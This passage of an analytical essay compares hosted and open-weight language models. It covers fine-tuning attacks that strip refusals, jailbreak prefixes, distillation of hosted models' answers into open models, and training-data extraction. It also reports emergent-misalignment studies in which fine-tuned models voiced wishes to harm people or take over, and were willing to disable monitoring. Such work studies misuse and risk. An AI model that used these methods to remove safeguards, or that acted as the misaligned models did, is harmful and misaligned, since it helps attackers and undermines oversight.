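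GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five, although simple forgetting should get worse with more training. Qi and colleagues suspect that the extra passes made the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. The size of the training steps mattered more. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the official guidelines recommend, Llama's rate after one pass through Alpaca was 46.4% instead of 16.1%. An honest customer could therefore make a model more harmful by choosing poor settings.

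The content of the examples matters too. The 100 questions that had such a large effect on GPT-4 came from a dataset about safety. The sample that Pelrine and colleagues print is a prejudiced question about Mexicans, with an answer that firmly corrects it. The answer is harmless, but a cautious model might decline to discuss the question, so the examples may have taught GPT-4 to engage with such questions. The sample from Alpaca is about meditation techniques. Both datasets count as benign, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect.

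The two papers also used the Alpaca dataset differently. Qi and colleagues removed 1,902 safety-related examples, to imitate a customer who takes no precautions, and used the remaining 50,000 or so. Pelrine and colleagues used 1,000 examples and do not mention removing any for safety. If they drew from the full dataset, about 37 of their examples would have been safety-related, which may have helped to preserve GPT-4's refusals. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same 1,000 examples raised GPT-3.5's rate on plain requests from 12.7% to 21.5%. GPT-4's refusals also seem to have been more robust than GPT-3.5's.

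In both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals most consistently for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues think the developers' safety data may have covered these categories less well, but say the cause could equally be the pre-training text.

### Why the rates do not line up

Ranking all these percentages together would be a mistake, as the figures for GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning show.

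| Study | Test requests | How the answers were judged | Untuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, main test | 330 of their own | GPT-4, top score only | 1.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, second test | 520 from AdvBench | Search for phrases of refusal | 0.4% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 59 from a mixed pool | A person, full or partial compliance | 6.8% |
| Pelrine and colleagues, plain request | 520 from AdvBench | GPT-4, top score only | 12.7% |
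| Pelrine and colleagues, with an opening | 520 from AdvBench | GPT-4, top score only | 63.7% |

The lowest and highest figures come from the same 520 requests. The opening words account for most of the difference, since they raised the rate from 12.7% to 63.7% in a single study. The rest must come from how the answers were judged, the system messages and perhaps the model version. In the main test by Qi and colleagues, changing only the system message moved the rate before fine-tuning between 0% and 5.5%.

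Looking at the increase instead of the level does not solve the problem, because a model that starts at 63.7% has less room to get worse. One could correct for this by asking what share of the remaining refusals the training removed. If $b$ is the rate before training and $a$ the rate after, both in percent, that share is

$$r = \frac{a - b}{100 - b}$$

For GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on ten harmful examples, $r$ is 89% in the main test of Qi and colleagues. In the tests of Pelrine and colleagues, it is 53% with plain requests and 71% with an opening. Some of the difference may be due to the examples, which were not the same ten. But the measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on how the request is made. For a single model fine-tuned on the 1,000 Alpaca examples, $r$ is 10% with plain requests and 64% with an opening.

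Comparisons within a study are safer, and one bears directly on comparison (a). An attacker with query access can use tricks such as supplying an opening. With GPT-3.5, this trick alone produced a rate of 63.7%, slightly more than the 59.4% that ten harmful training examples produced with plain requests. Combining the two raised the rate to 89.6%. With a model this weakly defended against prompts, an attacker could therefore reach most of that rate without fine-tuning.

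With GPT-4, the trick alone gave 0.8%, training on the 100 safe answers alone gave 37.3%, and the combination gave 71.2%. Nearly all of the increase depended on fine-tuning access. This suggests that fine-tuning helps an attacker most when the provider has trained the model well to resist attacks that use prompts alone.

However, the comparison probably makes GPT-4's refusals look stronger than they were, because it sets fine-tuning against only one simple trick. Pelrine and colleagues mention that more sophisticated jailbreaks existed. Measuring what fine-tuning access adds for a skilled attacker would require comparing the fine-tuned model with the untuned model under the best jailbreaks of the time, and the added harm would then be smaller than it appears in the tables.

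### What a judge's score says about harm

Qi and colleagues checked GPT-4's scores by having four of them score a total of 400 answers by the same rules. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they only had to separate harmful from harmless answers.

The first number is more relevant to the harmfulness rate, which depends on whether answers score a 4 or a 5. It shows only moderate agreement, but the people did not agree perfectly among themselves either. On a related measure, their agreement was 0.61 before they discussed their differences and 0.71 afterwards. The judge can therefore distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 89%, but probably not 87% from 92%.

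Other automatic judges can be much less accurate. For the model trained on 100 harmful examples, GPT-4 gave the top score to 91.8% of the answers, and a search for refusal phrases found none in 90.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 10.3%. That tool mainly detects toxic or explicit text, and instructions for fraud may contain neither.

Even with a perfect judge, compliance scores would be a poor measure of damage. The 11 categories count equally, so a request for campaign leaflets weighs as much as one for malware. The judge does not test whether the instructions work or check whether the user could have found them with a search engine. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not account for how realistic, practical and serious the harms are, and that measuring this would take experts in many fields. Zhan and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it contained useful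 information, but one of the authors decided what was useful.

Tests of general ability give some indirect evidence of how dangerous a model is without its refusals, since a model that complied with everything but wrote nonsense would be no danger. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and reasoning with a maximum score of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before fine-tuning and 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. Training on the harmless Alpaca data instead lowered the score more, to 6.68. An attacker who removed the refusals with harmful examples therefore kept most of the model's ability, though that ability was modest by later standards.

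These experiments give evidence about $p$, the share of would-be misusers who get an unrestricted model in the earlier calculation with invented numbers. They give little evidence about $u$, the harm each of those misusers can then do. Fine-tuning access clearly raised $p$ in 2023. Whether that mattered depended on what the model knew, and the same loss of refusals would be more serious in a more capable model.

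### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model in unintended ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, on code that contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that expressed a desire to kill people or take over the world. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general.

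Most of the model's answers were still normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team selected afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions that the team chose in advance, the share was 6%. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how often an ordinary user would run into the problem.

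*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational, so the code can't have been the whole cause. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user insecure code without a warning.

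Several teams followed this up in 2026, and the effect held in OpenAI's hosted models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times and used GPT-4o to rate the answers' alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
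|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (hosted) | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The refusal rate of GPT-4.1, the newer of the two OpenAI models, fell much further. Fine-tuning on secure code did not harm the hosted models, so fine-tuning itself is unlikely to be the cause. Costa and Vicente also found no statistically detectable loss of knowledge on MMLU in any of the four models, so a general breakdown does not explain the change.

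Fine-tuning can make a model misbehave even when the training data looks harmless, and dataset screening seems unlikely to catch such data. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art and similar matters. They averaged four measures: false answers on a test of truthfulness, hostile answers to open-ended questions, and the model's willingness in two invented scenarios to disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. The average rose from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

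In the same experiment, a further round of fine-tuning on harmless material, such as correct medical advice or general knowledge, repaired the damage from the earlier training and brought the average back down to between 0.05 and 0.08. Harmless data had weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments, so a dataset's effect evidently depends on the state of the model when training starts.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how general the problem is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion weights. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code by having both complete 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence was about betrayal by a trusted person. For one large model, the copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained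 on insecure code wrote that it would track the person down with a gun.

The researchers argue that the misalignment results from too much training. The larger open-weight models usually learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned only later, so stopping training early avoided most of the misalignment. The researchers could not stop GPT-4o's training partway, so they lowered the learning rate instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of what the model had learned about the task.

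Their own results limit this argument. When they trained the 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned by the same measure, and stopping early no longer helped unless the model missed much of what it was meant to learn. But their test questions are partly about harm and safety, so bad medical advice may simply be closer to what the test measures. Tagade and colleagues also found misalignment in open-weight models of 32 and 36 billion weights trained on data other than insecure code. The choice of data seems to matter more, and model size less, than Schreiber and Goldstein first suggest.

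Emergent misalignment probably matters little for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a crime needs a compliant model, not one that makes threats at random. The people most at risk are customers who unknowingly train on flawed data, and the users of their products. Customers can reduce that risk by testing the model on questions outside its task and by lowering the learning rate, which OpenAI's service now allows, but an attacker who wants to harm a product's users has no reason to do either.

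### Newer hosted models

The work on emergent misalignment is more recent than the three 2023 studies of refusals, but it measures hostility and dishonesty rather than compliance with harmful requests. A model can get worse in one respect without getting equally worse in the other. The alignment scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 therefore do not show how fine-tuning on ten harmful examples would affect their refusals, or whether OpenAI would accept the examples.

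These experiments show that OpenAI's checks still let some harmful changes through. The teams could question their fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which means OpenAI had trained and deployed them. Tagade and colleagues report that one experiment, which trained a misaligned GPT-4.1 to confuse its own writing with another model's, triggered OpenAI's safeguards. The earlier runs that made the model misaligned went ahead.

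None of these experiments covers GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model. This may be partly because GPT-4.1 was, according to Tagade and colleagues, the largest model that the public could fine-tune through OpenAI's service when they did their work. If a provider keeps its strongest models out of its fine-tuning service, the public can't use the service to remove those models' refusals, and the service exposes only the capabilities of older models. The experiments also don't cover other companies' hosted models, though researchers ran similar tests on some of them in 2025.

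## Experiments that fine-tune hosted and open-weight models alike

Of the teams that attacked OpenAI's models in 2023, only Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weight model, Llama-2, in the same way. In 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit in California, fine-tuned hosted models from three companies and compared them with open-weight models. OpenAI then attacked one of its own models to learn how dangerous it could become once published. Neither team had a model in both hosted and published form, so their results bear on comparison (b) only indirectly.

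### Four models before and after fine-tuning

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the strongest model that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each let customers fine-tune at the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also fine-tuned R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its much larger model R1.

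The team fine-tuned each model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested it with StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests in six categories. Another language model classified each answer as a refusal or not and, if not, rated how specific and convincing it was. A model that agrees to help but gives a vague answer gets a low score, so these scores cannot be compared with the harmfulness rates from 2023.

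Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost everything, and the highest score was Gemini's 6%. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. The hosted models' refusals held up no better than the open-weight model's.

The team adapted the training data to what each company would accept, so small differences between the four models' final scores mean little.

High scores can also be misleading. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, but when the researchers read its output, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality of its answers had dropped sharply. They instead reported a version that scored lower but still gave detailed answers, and so would have been more useful to a criminal.

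The team also wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped its attacks on the hosted models, although it expected more sophisticated attacks to get past one. It complained that developers "barely seem to be even trying" to defend models that customers can fine-tune. This is partly an argument for hosting, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still add such a filter, even to copies that customers had already trained, while DeepSeek has no way to add one to a model on someone else's computer. The two kinds of model looked alike in this test partly because the hosts had not used this defence.

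### More models and a comparison with prompts

Later that year Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, extended the work to five OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, and three Google models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash. They also attacked Claude 3 Haiku again, through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, while Google's Vertex AI platform did not.

The strongest kind of fine-tuning attack raised the hosted models' StrongREJECT scores close to 1, the maximum on this paper's scale. Less effective attacks left much of the protection in place. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after the simplest version and at least 0.7 after some of the others. An attacker's success in 2025 therefore depended more on skill than it had in 2023, when ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most requests.

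The paper also helps answer how much fine-tuning adds for someone who already knows the best jailbreaks, which the 2023 studies left open. The team tried several strong published jailbreaks on models it had not fine-tuned. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 on all of them and the other models scored below 0.5, compared with 0.8 or more after the strongest fine-tuning attacks. In comparison (a), then, fine-tuning access helped even a skilled attacker.

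The size of that advantage is uncertain. The researchers tried each jailbreak only once per request, although at least one of the methods relies on many repeated attempts, so an attacker who kept trying would probably do better. But the judge sometimes scored jailbreaks too highly. In the February test, one automated method rewrote a harmful request into a much milder question, and the judge still scored the answer as highly harmful.

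For open-weight models, Murphy and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have about eight billion weights each. They trained these models in a separate grid of experiments, varying the amount of harmful data, the learning rate and the number of epochs. Every attack brought the models' harmfulness scores close to the test's maximum at the highest settings, but no attack had much effect at the lowest.

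Fine-tuning could thus bring the open-weight models to the same result as the hosted ones, but the comparison is imperfect. The open models were small, and the team trained them under many settings it did not try on the hosted models. Some patterns in the hosted models' results also appeared only inconsistently in the small ones, which the researchers suspect is related to how capable a model is. The 70-billion-parameter model in the February test is a better counterpart to GPT-4o, but it is only one model.

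### What an attack costs

Murphy and colleagues paid about $50 on average to fine-tune a hosted model, and each job took between one and a half and four hours. The open-weight jobs took about 15 minutes on Nvidia's H100 chips. Much of this difference may come from model size, since a larger open-weight model would take longer too.

The paper does not give the cost of the open-weight jobs. As a rough estimate, renting eight H100s for fifteen minutes at $3 an hour each would cost $6. A model ten times as large might cost ten times as much, or $60, which is close to the price of a hosted job. Cost therefore gives an attacker who already knows which attack to use little reason to prefer one kind of model over the other.

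The difference matters more to an attacker who has to experiment. For each attack on each small model, the researchers tried 20 combinations of data and learning rate. On the assumptions above, those 20 runs would take five hours and cost $120. Twenty hosted jobs at the average price would cost $1,000 and take 30 to 80 hours if the attacker ran them one after another, and each job would give the provider another chance to notice the attack.

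Removing a model's refusals can take very little work, whether the model is hosted or open-weight. The team produced an unrestricted version of GPT-4.1 in less than an hour, with ten minutes of engineering time. This fits poorly with the statement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models. If "safeguards" means refusals, the difference was slight for this team in 2025, once it had worked out an attack. The statement is much more convincing if "safeguards" also includes filters and monitoring.

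After training, the attacker still has to pay to use the model, and open-weight models can be far cheaper to use. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared prices in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). One long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's hosted models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The same amount of text cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are advertised prices for models that had not been fine-tuned, and the cheapest model was also less capable in the simulation.

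### The "evil twin"

Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model that others can fine-tune, whether hosted or open-weight, amounts to also releasing its "evil twin", a model "equally capable as the original" that will help with any malicious purpose within its abilities.

There is strong evidence that the fine-tuned copy will comply with harmful requests, but weaker evidence that it is as capable as the original. The team tested four OpenAI models on 570 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Zhan and colleagues had used on GPT-4. After the strongest attacks, three of the models scored about as well as before, but GPT-4.1 mini scored worse after every kind of fine-tuning.

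With 570 questions, a score of around 80% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the test could have missed a small loss. An exam score is also weak evidence of whether a model can plan a crime. The researchers acknowledge that their judge does not check whether harmful answers are correct or complete, and that they tested only question answering, not tasks carried out with software tools. A cautious developer could sensibly assume equal capability, but the researchers did not measure it directly for harmful tasks.

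The phrase also omits where the twin runs, which matters because a provider can monitor and withdraw a twin it hosts, but not one that runs on someone else's computer.

In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, the evil-twin argument covers $p$, the share of attackers who get an unrestricted model, and $u$, the model's usefulness. It leaves out $T$, the time before someone cuts the attacker off. If the twins are equally useful, but the hosted twin's provider closes the attacker's account after one week while the open-weight twin stays in use for fifty, the open-weight twin does fifty times as much harm per successful attacker.

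That advantage exists only if the provider monitors how its models are used. The models that FAR.AI fine-tuned answered openly harmful test requests through the providers' own services, where the providers could have filtered the answers.

The evil-twin idea is easier to defend as advice on testing. *Illusory Safety* recommends that developers assume a model's refusals will fail and measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this for an open-weight model six months later.

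### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who lacks the means to build such a model from scratch.

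They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions. They then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles.

OpenAI wanted to know whether either version reached what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team compared them with three open-weight models and a version of the hosted model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level.

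| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about creating biological threats | Worse | About equal | Better |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Worse than the experts' consensus |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
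| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Better | Worse |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is a little less favourable to gpt-oss, placing it below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". It adds that two newer open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, were already competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology.

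Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser. On the long questions about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the experts. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the experts at finding errors in lab procedures, even though the team had added special training data for that task. This supports what Chan and colleagues expected, that removing safeguards is much easier than adding a dangerous ability. It also suggests that a cheap attack on such a model achieves much of what an expensive one would.

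The hacking results support the same conclusion. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. After fine-tuning, it solved slightly more of the professional-level puzzles, though the gain was within the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points below o3. Neither model completed a simulated network attack unaided. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

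The comparison is uneven. The team did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it would if they had been fine-tuned too. The team also compared gpt-oss, after an expensive attack that included biology training, with a version of the hosted model o3 that had only had its refusals removed. Even so, o3 did better on most tests.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to a matched comparison. OpenAI's hosted model o4-mini and gpt-oss do about equally well on general tests. The researchers trained both in the same way to refuse less, and both then did about equally well in biology. They used OpenAI's internal tools instead of the service that customers use, so the result compares the models but doesn't show what a customer could get past OpenAI's checks.

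OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the scores at which a model counts as High. Without those scores, outsiders can see that gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how close either model came to the limit. METR also pointed out that OpenAI did not consider attackers with more resources, or the possibility that, say, a biology start-up heavily retrains the model and publishes the result.

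### How far hosted models are ahead

gpt-oss and o3 are now well behind the best models, so comparison (c) needs newer figures. UK AISI found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best hosted ones in computer security. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

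A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to publish as an open-weight model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* places it "significantly below" the most recent leading models. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. The American models gained full control of the target system, the most severe result on this test, in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The tasks involved flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser, according to TechInformed.

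An attacker who needs that kind of control would find the hosted models useful but would have almost no use for Kimi K3, however cheap or unrestricted. But the institutes tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

Customers may also be able to fine-tune only older models such as GPT-4.1, which came out more than a year before GLM-5.2. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by only four to seven months, a hacker would probably do better downloading GLM-5.2 than fine-tuning the refusals out of GPT-4.1. The hosted models that customers can fine-tune can thus be less capable than open-weight models even when hosted models as a group are ahead.

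### Training an open-weight model on a hosted model's answers

An attacker can use both hosted and open-weight models. The outside reviewers of the gpt-oss study suggested measuring how well an open-weight model could handle the requests a hosted model refuses. OpenAI declined, saying that its hosted models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks used in most of the tests, so the result would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

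Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, studied a different way of combining hosted and open-weight models. They asked a hosted model harmless questions about chemistry, then fine-tuned open-weight models on its answers, starting from copies whose refusals someone else had already removed. They tested the fine-tuned models on eight tasks related to chemical weapons.

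To measure the effect, they calculated how much of the distance between the two models the training had closed. Let $m(W)$ be the open-weight model's score before training, $m(F)$ its score afterwards, and $m(S)$ the score of the hosted model with its safeguards bypassed. The share of the gap recovered is

$$\frac{m(F) - m(W)}{m(S) - m(W)}$$

For example, if training raised the open-weight model's score from 1.0 to 1.8 and the hosted model scored 3.0, the training would have recovered 0.8 of the 2.0-point gap, or 40%. In all the figures below, the hosted model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

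| Open-weight model | Training material | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Another set of harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

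The hosted model's answers seem to have caused the gain. When the researchers trained the open-weight models on chemistry textbooks or on their own answers instead, the gain was small or even negative. The hosted model's answers about more distant subjects also helped much less, so the open-weight models had probably not just learned its style.

Safeguards helped, since harmless answers recovered about a third less of the gap than harmful answers from the same hosted model. But harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus recovered more of the gap than harmful answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So even if a provider keeps its safeguards equally strict, its models' answers can become more useful for misuse as the models improve.

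The scores are a rough measure of danger, produced by a language model that compared written instructions. This judge agreed with human experts in 88% of the pairs they both assessed, but it lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes the researchers planted. In chemistry, one undetected mistake can make a procedure useless. The 71.1% is also a share of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-weight model presumably remained much further from Claude 4 Opus itself.

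This attack needs only query access to the hosted model, so a provider cannot prevent it by refusing to sell fine-tuning. Each question and answer is harmless on its own, so a filter for dangerous content has nothing to block. The attacker ends up with an open-weight model on their own computer that has some of the hosted model's ability but is outside any provider's control. In the earlier calculation, better hosted models therefore raise $u_{\text{open}}$ as well as $u_{\text{hosted}}$.

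It also complicates the question of marginal risk. The attacker needed the open-weight model to have something to train, and the hosted model to add to its knowledge, so each developer could truthfully say that its own model was not enough.

Companies already train models on each other's answers, a practice called distillation, though usually for commercial reasons. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which Fortune (2026) reported as an allegation. Anthropic has an interest in the claim because it competes with these companies and used the case to argue for export controls on chips. It also says that models trained this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but it does not accuse the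 three companies of seeking help with weapons.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through patterns across many accounts and caught MiniMax's while it was still under way. A host can therefore sometimes recognise distillation even when no single request looks suspicious. Someone using Kaunismaa and colleagues' method would be harder to detect, because it needed only thousands of answers, while the alleged campaigns used millions. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers vet customers before giving them advanced scientific help, and that developers of open-weight models test how this kind of training affects their models before release, allowing for future improvements in hosted models.

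## Experiments on other harms: extracted text, leaked signals and deceived users

Most of the experiments so far measured whether a model would help its user do something harmful. A customer with fine-tuning access may also be able to extract text from a hosted model's training data, learn something about its secret weights, or build a chatbot that misleads its users. Open-weight models share the first and third risks, but the second exists only because a hosted model's weights are secret.

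### Memorised text

A language model may learn to reproduce a passage word for word if the passage appears often enough in its pre-training data. *The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann, 2024) calls a piece of training data memorised if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. A user who deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy has extracted the data.

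Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that a model's weights hold statistical relationships rather than text stored as in a database, and that a model usually generates text partly at random. It may therefore produce a memorised passage on one attempt and not on the next. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) estimates that 100,000 queries would be enough to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. The model had memorised much more of the novel, but extracting it could take up to about 3 × 10²¹ queries, which is too many to be practical.

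Extraction matters for privacy and copyright. More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse AI developers of infringing copyright, and Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley used to represent AI companies in some of these cases. Grimmelmann takes the broader view that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, even if no one extracts it. If courts adopt the narrower test, a fine-tuning service that makes extraction easy could weaken its provider's legal position.

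### Undoing the chat training

A model that has only been pre-trained continues whatever text it receives, so researchers can test what it has memorized by giving it the start of a passage. A chatbot replies to the user instead, which makes memorized text harder to extract. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes a prompt that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style. Much of the output was nonsense, but a small fraction matched the pre-training data word for word. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that ChatGPT produced training data 150 times as often under this attack as in normal use. That ratio alone is a poor measure of the damage, because the normal rate may have been very low.

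The 2023 attack needed only query access. Milad Nasr and colleagues, who had also worked on that attack, presented one that used fine-tuning at the ICLR conference in 2025. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes how the fine-tuning removed the chat training, so that hosted models went back to continuing text. Nasr's team then extracted memorised passages of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Fine-tuning was therefore a second way to extract memorised text, which prompts had already done, but a provider may find it easier to block one known prompt than every dataset with this effect.

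Open-weight models have the same weakness, and it is easier to exploit. The 2023 team also extracted gigabytes of training data from models such as Pythia and LLaMA, which it could run itself. Developers often publish the version of a model from before its chat training, so an attacker has no chat training to undo. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 200 books from Books3, a collection developers have often used for pre-training. The amount memorised varied widely between models and between books. In the most extreme cases, a model had memorised an entire book, and the researchers could get it to reproduce the book almost word for word.

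Someone with the weights can also calculate the probability of any passage directly, instead of collecting thousands of answers and hoping it turns up.

### Books from plot summaries

The most striking and most disputed results come from a paper by Liu and colleagues, first posted in March 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through OpenAI's and Google's own services, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 through Tinker, a commercial service for training open-weight models. They taught each model to expand plot summaries into full prose, an ordinary task for a writing assistant. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 books excluded from the fine-tuning data and collected 100 answers for each passage.

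Their main measure is coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a run of at least five consecutive words that also appears in any of the answers. They exclude matches that repeat five or more consecutive words from the summary.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning on other books by the same author as the test book, the three models averaged 35.2%. They averaged 48.5% when the team trained them only on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on other authors' books, and coverage reached 85 to 90% for some books. The two averages come from different test books. The second set included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and coverage tended to be higher for popular books, so the higher average doesn't show that Murakami's novels make better training data.

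Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on machine-written stories had a much smaller effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books reactivates text memorized in pre-training, because the pre-training data almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the machine-written stories.

The longest passages, some of more than 460 words, are strong evidence of extraction. DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced over 400 consecutive words from Joan Didion's essay collection *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*, and GPT-4o reproduced about 200 from Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie's novel *Americanah*. A 400-word match is too long to be chance, and the summaries were only about half as long as the passages they described.

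As with the 2023 tests of refusals, it's less clear how much fine-tuning adds to what prompts can do. The 7.4% comes from giving the unmodified GPT-4o the same plot summaries, which is a weak attack. Liu and colleagues mention that Ahmed Ahmed's team extracted book text from hosted models earlier in 2026, using only jailbreaks and repeated requests to continue.

### Why a five-word match proves little

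Critics of the paper accept the long passages as evidence of memorisation but object to the coverage figures. Writers often produce the same five words independently, so researchers in this field usually require a match of about 50 tokens before they call it memorisation. Coverage also adds up matches from all the answers, so many small coincidences can look like extensive memorisation.

Suppose a chapter has 1,000 words, and each answer a model writes happens to share one five-word phrase with it. One answer then covers 0.5% of the chapter. If $n$ answers each match a phrase in a random place, the expected coverage is about

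$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^n$$

| Answers | Coverage with a five-word minimum | Coverage with a 37-word minimum |
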